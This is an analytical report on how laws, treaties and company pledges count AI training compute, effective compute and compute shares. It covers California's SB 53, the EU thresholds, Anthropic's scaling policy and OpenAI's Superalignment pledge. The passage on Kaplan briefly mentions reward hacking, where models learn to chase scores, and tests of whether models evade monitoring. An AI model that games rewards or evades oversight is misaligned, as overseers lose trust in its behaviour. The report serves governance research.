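California's SB 53 counts both integer and floating-point operations towards its threshold of 10^26. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The definition does not mention synthetic data, teacher models or experiments. It also sets no minimum size for a modification, so on a literal reading, a start-up could become a frontier developer by lightly fine-tuning an openly released model that is already above the threshold. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

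The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need new legislation. The question of whether new legislation is needed could first arise with a small model distilled from a very large one.

New York's amended RAISE Act now follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the original act, a frontier model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The legislature removed the cost test and the clause on distillation, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and adopted California's revenue test for large developers.

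Both states use the same threshold as the revoked federal order of 2023, 10^26. According to the Epoch AI article, the standard way to measure compute under that order was to add pre-training and post-training (all the later stages), without counting synthetic data. Erben and colleagues advised the EU to move to 10^26 as well, because its lower threshold would include older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They would rather regulators examine the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

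The EU has two rules for which compute counts. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose above 10^23 operations, counting only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. For the 10^25 threshold, it uses a wider, cumulative count.

MIRI's draft treaty defines a "training run" as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, iterative self-play and large searches for good training settings. Because the definition covers a process rather than a model's history, training a teacher model for distillation counts as a separate run. The treaty's limit applies to every run, so the teacher could not exceed it either. This closes much of the distillation loophole, which is largest where a law regulates the student model but not the teacher. A developer could still train a chain of models, each just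 below the limit and each learning from the previous one.

| Computation | EU guidelines (10^25 test) | California and New York | MIRI's draft | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts as a training run | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | Counts, including rejected samples | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Training a teacher | Exempt | Not mentioned | A run of its own | Counts, unless openly available |
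| Failed runs and experiments | Exempt if only people learn from them | Not mentioned | Runs of their own | Counts |
| Merged models | All combined parameters count | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Counts, unless openly available |
| Changes by another company | Duties above a third of the original compute | Added to the original run | A post-training run | Modifier counts its own work; an open original is exempt |

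### The widest definition

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes a cap of 10^27 operations on training and a much broader way of counting them. He counts every earlier digital computation that could have changed a model's output if its result had been different, and calls this set of computations the compute causal graph. A computation stays in the graph unless there is a clear reason to think it had no influence. If another model produced some of the training data, the graph also includes that model's training, and so on. The tracing stops where a human has significantly changed the material.

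For a model trained on human-written text, this gives the usual total. A distilled model's total includes its teacher's computation, and a fine-tuned model's total includes the original model's computation. The graph contains each computation once, so a shared ancestor is counted only once in a model's total.

Counting the compute used to train a model's ancestors adds relatively little while training runs are growing quickly. If every model uses four times as much compute as the one before and learns from its output, all the ancestors together add only a third of the latest model's compute (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ...). Once a cap stops runs from growing, the ancestors matter much more. Under a cap of 10^27 operations, a developer that trained each model with 2 × 10^26 operations, on text from the previous one, would reach the cap with its fifth model. The sixth would be illegal even though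 its own training run was no larger than the first. Someone who wants to stop AI systems from improving their successors might welcome that, but the parties would need to know that they were agreeing to it.

A company could apply this definition to its own models by recording every model and private dataset that went into each one. Applying it to public data is much harder. The web contains a lot of text written by chatbots, and each passage brings that chatbot's training into the graph unless a person has changed the passage significantly. Aguirre does not define a significant change. Under a literal reading of the definition, a new model trained on the web would inherit the compute of most large models released before it, and nearly every developer would be over the limit.

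His treatment of discarded trials is also easy to exploit. If a developer trains twenty versions and a program picks the best, all twenty count because no person interrupts the chain, but if a person picks the best, only that version counts. A company could cut its total by 95% by having an employee confirm the program's choice. The graph shows what narrower definitions leave out, but it can't serve as a legal definition without a firm rule on where to stop. Exempting open resources, as Casper and colleagues propose, would provide one.

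### One model, five totals

In a hypothetical case, a developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of which came from a larger teacher model. The teacher has 500 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of human text. It generated four trillion tokens, and the developer discarded three trillion of them. During reinforcement learning, the new model generates five trillion tokens and is trained on two trillion of them. Fine-tuning uses too little compute to matter here.

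| Computation added | Operations | Running total | Definition that stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.0 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^24 | |
| Learning in reinforcement learning | 1.2 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 | Parameter updates only |
| Writing attempts in reinforcement learning | 1.0 × 10^24 | 8.2 × 10^24 | Erben and colleagues; probably California and New York |
| Teacher's writing | 4.0 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | European Commission |
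| Teacher's training | 4.5 × 10^25 | 5.7 × 10^25 | Aguirre, if people chose which runs to discard |
| One abandoned run and small experiments | 5.0 × 10^24 | 6.2 × 10^25 | Casper and colleagues |

The largest total is more than eight times the total for parameter updates. The model passes the EU threshold only if the total includes the compute used to generate text with the teacher model. Even then, an honest estimate within the Commission's 30% margin could be 9.4 × 10^24, just below the threshold.

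If the law counts only parameter updates, a developer gains by having the model generate many more attempts and training it on a few very good ones. If generating the attempts also counts, as it probably does in California and New York, the developer gains by doing more of the work through synthetic data.

The Commission's boundary gives developers an incentive to train one very large teacher and distill it into many products, and also to publish the synthetic data the teacher generates. If the developer in this example released the teacher's four trillion tokens, they would count as public synthetic data, and the total would fall to 8.2 × 10^24 with no change to the model.

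The widest boundaries remove most of these incentives but create others. A developer would run fewer experiments and build more on open models, whose compute Casper and colleagues exempt. It might also prefer to train from scratch on human-written text, because a model that doesn't derive from earlier models has a lower compute total.

If every stage were ten times larger, the student would reach 8.2 × 10^25 operations, as California would probably count them, and stay below the threshold. The teacher, at 4.5 × 10^26, would be a frontier model, so a company that trained both would still have duties under the law. Another company that bought the teacher's text and trained only the student would have no such duties.

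### Proposed remedies

Casper and colleagues argue that a developer should generally count all the compute it uses on a project before the final system exists, including through services it buys from others. They exempt openly available resources because records for these are often poor and every competitor can use them anyway. A developer could exploit this exemption by releasing a half-finished model and then excluding it from the count, so they suggest that regulators still count anything the developer itself released in roughly the previous six months. A company could still avoid the rule by waiting longer, but six months is a long delay in this industry.

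They would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that a compute limit doesn't discourage it. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because safety techniques often improve capabilities too. The disagreement matters less for testing a finished model for dangerous abilities, since this doesn't change the model and the Commission already exempts evaluations. It matters more for safety training, which does change the model, because a company under a cap would have an incentive to describe ordinary fine-tuning as safety work.

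They also propose separate thresholds for compute and cost, with duties applying if a developer crosses either one. A developer could stay under a compute threshold by using more human-written text, which is expensive but needs no computation, or under a cost threshold by using more model-written text, which is cheap but needs computation. A cost threshold also helps when a company buys a teacher model's answers, since the company knows the price but not the number of operations. New York's original law applied only to models that crossed both thresholds, which made it easier to avoid. However, a dollar threshold would need frequent revision as the price of computing changes.

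Finally, Casper and colleagues want developers to file itemised reports that an auditor can check, with a reason for every estimate and exemption. They would allow reasonable estimates and have regulators revise the standards as often as every quarter. They acknowledge the regulatory burden and the security risk of sending sensitive information to a government. The reports would be worth that burden and risk under a cap, where rivals need to know that they are counting the same things.

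Erben and colleagues aim for less paperwork. A developer would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. In practice, these two tests exclude most synthetic data generation, the training of most auxiliary models and all discarded branches, although Erben and colleagues describe their approach as inclusion by default. Developers could also skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked about them.

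That allowance is sensible for a trigger, but under a cap it would give every party up to 20% in untracked compute. Small computations can also have noticeable effects. One training stage taught Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, to prefer useful answers. The stage took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the model's training compute, and raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

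The Epoch AI article questions whether any list of stages will remain adequate for long. Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained its model Kimi K2 in practice environments that other models had built, including the tools, tasks and grading rules. Existing counting rules don't clearly cover the compute used to build those environments. A model's abilities also depend on the tools available when it is used, such as web search, which add nothing to its training compute.

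The article suggests more research on how each kind of compute affects capability, and using evaluations alongside compute thresholds. Evaluations would detect a strong student model however much compute its teacher used, but only after the developer had trained the student, so they can't replace a limit that has to apply before training. The article also suggests regulating whole organisations. If a limit covered everything a company computes, nobody would need to assign a teacher or a failed experiment to a particular model. But the limit would require separating AI development from serving customers. Synthetic data and reinforcement learning would be hard to classify under this approach too, since both consist largely of a model generating text.

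## Effective compute

A fixed limit on training operations becomes less restrictive as developers find better data, model designs and training methods. Effective compute is a unit meant to account for these gains.

### Three uses of the word

Engineers sometimes use "effective speed" to mean a chip's speed after allowing for utilisation. For example, 10,000 H100s with a combined peak of about 10^19 operations per second have an effective speed of 4 × 10^18 at 40% utilisation. MIRI's draft treaty uses "effective" for the unadjusted sum of a cluster's peak ratings, so 16 H100s have an effective capacity of 253,440 TPP. Forecasters and AI developers usually use "effective compute" to mean training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms.

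A clause that capped "effective compute" without defining it could therefore limit either a speed or an amount of work. From here on, the phrase has the meaning forecasters and developers give it.

### The comparison with an older method

To find the factor, a developer asks how many operations an older method would have needed to produce an equally good model. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. It knows how the 2025 method improves with size, so it can calculate that this method would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model. Physical compute has tripled and effective compute has risen tenfold, so the multiplier for better algorithms is about 3.3.

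Davidson then repeats the comparison at the 2025 size. If the company used the 2026 method with only 10^25 operations, the 2025 method might need 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, which gives a multiplier of 2.5. Both multipliers are correct, and they differ because many improvements help large runs more than small ones.

For this reason, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the multiplier as a function of compute. If the old method needs C operations to reach a result, the new one needs C ÷ f(C). In Davidson's example, f(10^26) is 3.3 and f(2.5 × 10^25) is 2.5.

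A cap on training would stop runs from growing, so the lower figure is the relevant one for an agreement. Davidson guesses that companies calculate the higher figure, and that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from this calculation. He expects the difference to be small in practice, since companies probably measure every few months and their runs grow little in that time.

### Estimating the multiplier from training loss

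One way to compare methods is by pretraining loss, the model's error in predicting text. A developer trains models of several sizes with the old method and fits a curve to their losses, typically

loss = floor + a × C^(−b)

where C is training compute and the fit supplies a and b. The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since no model can predict text perfectly. The developer then finds the point at which the old curve reaches the new model's loss.

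Nobody knows exactly where the floor is, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki lists this among the weaknesses of loss as a shared measure, according to Mint's *Explained*. Suppose b is 0.1, close to the value that Gundlach and colleagues measured, and a new method lowers the loss from 2.5 to 2.4 with the same compute. If the floor is 1.9, the old method would have needed 6.2 times the compute to reach 2.4. If the floor is 1.7, it would have needed 3.8 times. Two parties who agreed on the measured losses and on b could therefore still disagree about whether efficiency had risen fourfold.

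Loss is also a poor guide when the training data changes. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on datasets from different years and had to compare them on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than on loss.

### Estimating it from benchmark scores

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses benchmark scores instead of loss. It fits a single scale to 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. The scale can therefore be used to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

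To turn capability into compute, they assume

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimate k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average is 0.168, which means that ten times the compute raises capability by about 0.39. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a factor of about six, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

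The estimate is very uncertain, mostly because of k. The first Llama family gives a fivefold yearly gain, Llama 2 a fourfold gain, and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold gain. The combined range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it. When they followed the most efficient models of each period instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

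The conversion between capability points and compute for the whole industry is based on twelve Llama models. That is a weak basis for a treaty, but as an estimate of the general pace it seems reasonable to cautious readers because the central figure is broadly consistent with earlier work.

Loss and benchmarks can lead to completely different estimates of the same model's effective compute. The next table lists the losses of four OpenAI models alongside their capability scores from Ho and colleagues. The losses come from Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, as reproduced by IT之家. The last column uses Ho and colleagues' average value of k.

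| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Effective compute, as a multiple of GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 1.77 | 1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.09 | 7 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.28 | 21 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.51 | 82 |

o3 is hardly better than GPT-4o when measured by loss, but its effective compute is 82 times GPT-4o's when measured by benchmarks. That multiple ranges from 40 to 480 depending on which Llama family is used to estimate k. The true figure may well be lower, because o3 reasons at length before answering and the Llama models did not. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to increasing pretraining compute about tenfold, though each answer costs much more.

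### Whether the gains depend on scale

Ho and colleagues assumed that a new method helps small and large runs equally, because they lacked the data to check. Gundlach and colleagues tested this on small language models, comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that transformers began to replace in 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss of 4.4. If that trend holds up to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model of 2023, the LSTM would need 352 times as much compute as even an early transformer.

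Most of the other changes tested helped by less than a factor of two, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the gains measured one at a time predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold improvement. A negotiator who multiplied the gains from a rival's published improvements could therefore overestimate its progress.

Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. An earlier study, also led by Ho, had estimated a 22,000-fold gain, or 2.8-fold a year. The move to transformers and a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between larger models and more text together make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale, and both help large runs most.

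Measured efficiency growth therefore depends heavily on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as the runs get bigger. They are always about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the growth rate with that reference is zero.

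The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the results for 2023 rest on a long extrapolation. If those results hold, a cap on compute would also slow algorithmic progress. Developers would lose the extra benefit some methods bring at larger sizes, and might never notice methods that show little benefit in small runs.

Progress would probably not stop, though. Patel and Han held compute at 10^19 operations and found that, between 2019 and 2025, better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better model recipes raised it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, with no growth in the size of the run. This rate may overstate progress under a universal cap, because researchers developed those recipes and datasets while the industry's runs were growing. An agreement also has to specify whether better data counts, because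 a multiplier for model recipes alone would miss most of the gain found here.

### How a fixed cap drifts

If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a fixed cap in operations permits 36 times as much effective compute after two years. Under a cap of 10^26, a developer could then train a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10^27 operations at the start. To keep effective compute at 10^26, the parties would have to cut the physical limit to 2.8 × 10^24. Other estimates give smaller or larger cuts:

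| Estimate | Gain per year | Effective compute under a fixed cap of 10^26, after two years | Physical cap that keeps effective compute at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, at 10^19 operations | 1.9 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 4.4 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Earlier study led by Ho | 2.8 | 8.0 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
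| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 9 | 8.1 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^24 |

The estimates cover different years and kinds of model, so some of the spread is real variation. But the full range that Ho and colleagues give, a factor of 1 to 50 a year, would put the physical cap after two years anywhere from 10^26 down to 4 × 10^22.

The right rate also depends on what the parties want to prevent. *GATE* (2025), a paper by Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues on modelling the economic effects of AI automation, points out that algorithmic progress may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than it enables new ones. If so, a cap meant to hold back the most advanced models would erode more slowly than one meant to keep today's capabilities away from smaller developers.

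A cap on effective compute would have to specify a reference method, a training dataset, a test and a run size for the comparison. Someone would also have to recalculate the multiplier whenever a developer changed its methods. The parties could avoid most of the extrapolation by training one reference model with the agreed method and 10^26 operations. A new model would comply if it did no better than the reference model on the agreed test. This rule would cap capability, however, and measuring compute would only help a developer predict, before training, whether a model would exceed the cap.

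### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

The best-known commitment that uses effective compute is in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy sets out the safeguards Anthropic will adopt as its models become more dangerous. The company promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months regardless. It described effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have taken to train without improvements in technique, and gave loss on a test set as an example of how to track it. It published no formula, test set or reference model, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation.

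This became a problem in June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model beat Claude 3 Opus, the company's previous best, on most published benchmarks, but Anthropic said it had not reached the fourfold threshold. Anthropic ran safety tests anyway. Readers who saw a clear advance had to rely on the company's statement about the multiplier.

The benchmark method, which did not exist at the time, supports Anthropic. Ho and colleagues score Claude 3 Opus at 1.67 and the June 2024 Sonnet at 1.81. This implies that Sonnet had 2.3 times the effective compute of Opus, and less than four times with any of the three Llama slopes. The updated October 2024 Sonnet scores 1.97, which implies six times the effective compute of Opus, and more than four times with every slope.

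Tracking only loss would have missed the later advances. Anthropic's figures, as reported by IT之家, show almost no difference in pretraining loss between the June 2024 Sonnet, the October version and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a company that tracked only loss could have honestly reported no increase in effective compute. Yet the three models score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning has about 11 times the effective compute of the June model, based on scores from Ho and colleagues.

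Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024. It kept the factor of four but applied it to automated tests in areas relevant to serious risks. It added a second trigger for six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and in drawing out a model's abilities. It also acknowledged that effective compute is an imperfect proxy for capability.

The company used the same unit to define a dangerous acceleration of AI research. It estimated that the effective compute of the leading models grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, and set the threshold at two years of that growth in one year, or roughly 1,000-fold. The figures from Ho and colleagues imply a similar pace, with frontier scores rising by 0.55 a year, equivalent to 26-fold growth in effective compute. At either rate, the leading models pass a fourfold trigger about every five months.

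By 2026, Anthropic was tracking progress with a capability index based on the work of Ho and colleagues. It introduced the index in its policy evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Such an index uses benchmark scores without converting them into compute, which avoids the least certain step.

### Claude models below 10^26 operations

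On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress was the main cause of the recent growth in model capabilities. He disclosed that most Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of their compute had usually been too high. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

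backslashN (2026) says in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and considers the figure very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Some plans would let researchers publish better algorithms freely, on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models need less compute than outsiders thought, smaller clusters that nobody monitors may soon be large enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute.

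The same day, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 operations can miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. The company has recommended 10^25 instead since June. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers, so the lower threshold might affect it more than most.

Algorithmic progress would cancel a tenfold cut in about 15 months at a sixfold yearly gain, or in about three years at a 2.1-fold gain. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more algorithm research, even if training runs barely grow. Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to expect progress to slow under a cap, since discovering better methods may require larger runs. How fast a fixed cap would lose its effect depends largely on which of these influences is stronger, and nobody has yet observed a frontier developer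 working under such a cap.

### The case for the unit and its problems

The argument for effective compute is that it tracks capability, which is what most limits are meant to control. A limit set in effective compute allows efficient and wasteful developers the same capability, and neither can escape it by shifting effort from hardware to algorithms. The *GATE* paper lists several weaknesses, including that effective compute ignores the difference between sequential and parallel computation. It uses the measure anyway, partly because major AI companies rely on it in their planning.

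Companies use effective compute for planning, but it is harder to use between rivals because the multiplier is a trade secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. However, OpenAI published its loss figures despite the advantage this gave competitors, and Anthropic did the same two weeks later. An auditor could also be given access to evidence that the public can't see. METR had such access, but it found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to read it.

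The multiplier also differs by task. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than expected from their overall scores and worse on a benchmark that involves images, while some Google models showed the reverse. A single multiplier would therefore understate the coding progress of a model that specializes in coding. Parties could measure only the abilities that worry them, as Anthropic did in its 2024 revision, but they would then need a separate multiplier for each ability, based on less data.

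Under a cap, developers would gain from looking less efficient than they are, a problem that doesn't arise in a company's private planning. They could choose unflattering test data or put less effort into the agreed benchmarks. Kaplan warns that developers could manipulate loss in this way, and that limiting pretraining alone could push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He would rather combine capability benchmarks, resident auditors, a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor, and tests of whether models can evade monitoring.

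These problems are manageable when a company applies a trigger to itself. But if rivals agree to a cap on effective compute, a twofold error in the multiplier would halve or double the number of operations one side may use for training. Rivals would do better to write the limit in operations and use estimates of the multiplier to decide how fast to lower it.

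## Shares of compute and chip-hours

A company can promise a fraction of its compute without revealing how much it has. This makes percentages attractive for dividing compute between safety research and other work, or for limiting one country's compute to a fraction of another's. But the same percentage can stand for very different amounts, depending on what it is a percentage of.

### The four parts of a share

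A share needs a numerator (the compute that serves the stated purpose), a denominator (the total to compare it with), a unit for measuring both, and a period. Suppose a company has 100,000 identical chips, half of which serve customers, and its safety team uses 10,000 chips for the first 15 days of a 30-day month. The team uses 3.6 million of the month's 72 million chip-hours, or 5%. If the denominator leaves out the chips that serve customers, the share is 10%. If the period also covers only those 15 days, the share is 20%.

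A chip-hour is one chip held for one hour, whatever work it does. Chip-hours work well for measuring shares of compute because the software that assigns jobs to chips must track which chips each job holds and for how long. Each chip-hour normally belongs to one job or to idle time, so the shares add up to 100%.

Counting operations would require knowing the utilisation of every job. If safety research holds 10% of the chip-hours but runs at 15% utilisation, while everything else runs at 40%, it accounts for only 4% of the operations. Chip-hours better reflect what the company gave up, since nobody else could use those chips while they were reserved. They are a worse measure of how much research took place, because a team that reserves chips and leaves them idle uses as many chip-hours as one that keeps them busy.

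With only one kind of chip, the chip's speed cancels out of the fraction. Most large companies own several kinds, so they have to weight each chip-hour by the quality of the chip, usually by converting it into H100-equivalent hours. Consider a company that does all its research on 100,000 H200s and serves its customers with 100,000 GB300s, with every chip in use all the time. The weights here are the ones given earlier for the two chips:

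| Weight of a GB300 | H200s it equals | Research as a share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain chip-hours) | 1 | 50% |
| 8-bit peak speed | 2.5 | 29% |
| TPP | 3.8 | 21% |
| Epoch AI's inference index | 8 | 11% |

In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) converted chips into H100-equivalents by processing performance, which he considered most relevant to training and a strong proxy for inference. The proxy looks weaker now that a GB300 can do eight times an H200's work on some inference jobs. Plain chip-hours are clearly the worst choice in this example because they count the two chips equally. Choosing among the other weights is harder, and a company under a cap on research would favour whichever makes its research chips count for the least. The parties should therefore fix the weights before anyone knows which party they will benefit.

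### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI started a team called Superalignment, with four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the company's compute pledge twice. In the opening, OpenAI promises the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Further down, the company says that work on the problem as a whole will receive "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

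The wording allows at least three readings:

- OpenAI would set aside a fifth of the chips it had in July 2023, and keep them on alignment for four years.
- It would set aside a fifth of the chip-hours it had already secured, and spread them over four years. If it had secured its fleet for only one year, this would come to a twentieth of that fleet at any time.
- It would give alignment a fifth of all the compute it obtained during the four years.

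The South China Morning Post described the pledge as a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which does not resolve the ambiguity. The words "to date" in the pledge are strong evidence against the third reading, and the first seems the most natural. Even on the first reading, "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

The difference between a fixed fleet and a growing one soon became large. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The next table uses the end-of-2023 figure for July 2023, when the fleet was probably smaller.

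| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fleet (gigawatts) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| A fifth of the 2023 fleet (gigawatts) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| The same, as a share of the current fleet | 20% | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| A fifth of the current fleet (gigawatts) | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

By the end of 2025, a fifth of the current fleet was more than nine times a fifth of the 2023 fleet. A pledge fixed at a fifth of the 2023 fleet shrank even faster as a share of total computing power, because newer chips do more computation per watt. If the 2023 fleet were all H100s, a fifth of it would equal 1.6% of the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that Epoch estimates for the end of 2025. If the 2023 fleet were all A100s, the figure would be 0.8%.

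The announcement is also unclear about the numerator, the compute that counts toward the 20%. The opening sentence dedicates the compute to "this effort", meaning the new team's work, while the later one dedicates it to the problem, to which OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. In May 2024, less than eleven months into the four years, Fortune (2024) reported that the Superalignment team had never received the 20%, according to half a dozen sources familiar with its work. This is strong evidence that OpenAI broke the promise as worded in the opening sentence, but weaker evidence that it broke the later version, since other teams could in principle have used the rest on alignment. The announcement gives no starting quantity, yearly schedule or way for outsiders to check compliance, so OpenAI could have fallen far short under one reading while claiming to comply under another.

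### Anthropic's 6% and 12%

Anthropic has published a measurement of past compute use, which is easier to interpret than a promise. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three quantities that the company wants the public to be able to follow. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic included it partly because the company considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

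Between 13 and 20 July 2026, safety work took 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development, and 12% of the compute in the part led by AI agents. Safety work here includes alignment, interpretability (the study of how a model works inside) and evaluations, according to Infobae.

The 12% is a share of a smaller total than the 6%, so the two figures can't be added together or treated as ends of a range. Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to 12% of the company's "computing resources" went towards safety monitoring. That wording changes the denominator from research compute to the whole company's compute, and the numerator from all safety work to one kind. Because safety work led by agents can't exceed all safety work, the two figures imply that agent-led research used at most about half of the research compute.

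Both denominators exclude the compute that serves customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference for its customers. If Anthropic divided its compute in the same proportion in July 2026, which is far from certain, the 6% would be 3.6% of the compute in use. The denominators probably also exclude the compute used to screen customers' conversations for misuse. Counting this screening as safety work would raise the share again.

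When work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so it calls the figures conservative, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic also cautions that safety research may need less compute than training a frontier model, according to another Infobae article. A study of an existing model's behaviour, for example, can be valuable without using many chips. A low share therefore shows that safety accounts for a small part of the company's chip use, but it is weaker evidence of how the company allocates its staff.

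One week is also a short period. If a single training run had taken half of that week's research compute, and its chips had switched to serving customers when it ended, the safety share would have doubled to 12% without any extra safety work. Anthropic plans to publish these measures regularly, which would help readers tell such jumps from real changes in priorities. It expects the numbers to shift if companies coordinate on pacing.

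### Logging every job

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any plan to slow AI development needs an account of how companies use their compute. Without one, a company that agreed to delay a training run, or to keep a new model away from its researchers, could break the promise on unmonitored chips. His group, the AI Futures Project, published a more detailed version a week later.

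*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job in a database, along with its GPU-hours (chip-hours on AI chips), chip type and time window. For a research job, the log would also include the owner, the code and datasets, and links to any other jobs or AI agents it started. For inference, it would record the model, the number of tokens, the requesting account, and whether the output feeds into training. The company would also keep the transcript, except where it has promised a customer not to retain data. For a monitoring job, the log would include a link to the job it monitors.

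The company then converts the GPU-hours into one unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and sorts the jobs into categories with a combination of AI classifiers and human reviewers. It estimates idle compute separately, including spare chips on standby, downtime and new racks that have not started work. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research:

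| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer inference that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer inference | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers (checks for misuse) | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the capabilities share, which falls from 66% to 20%. The example also shows how much Anthropic's choice of denominator matters. Non-capabilities research rises from 4% to 11% of all compute but from 6% to 37% of research compute, although the amount of compute it uses less than triples.

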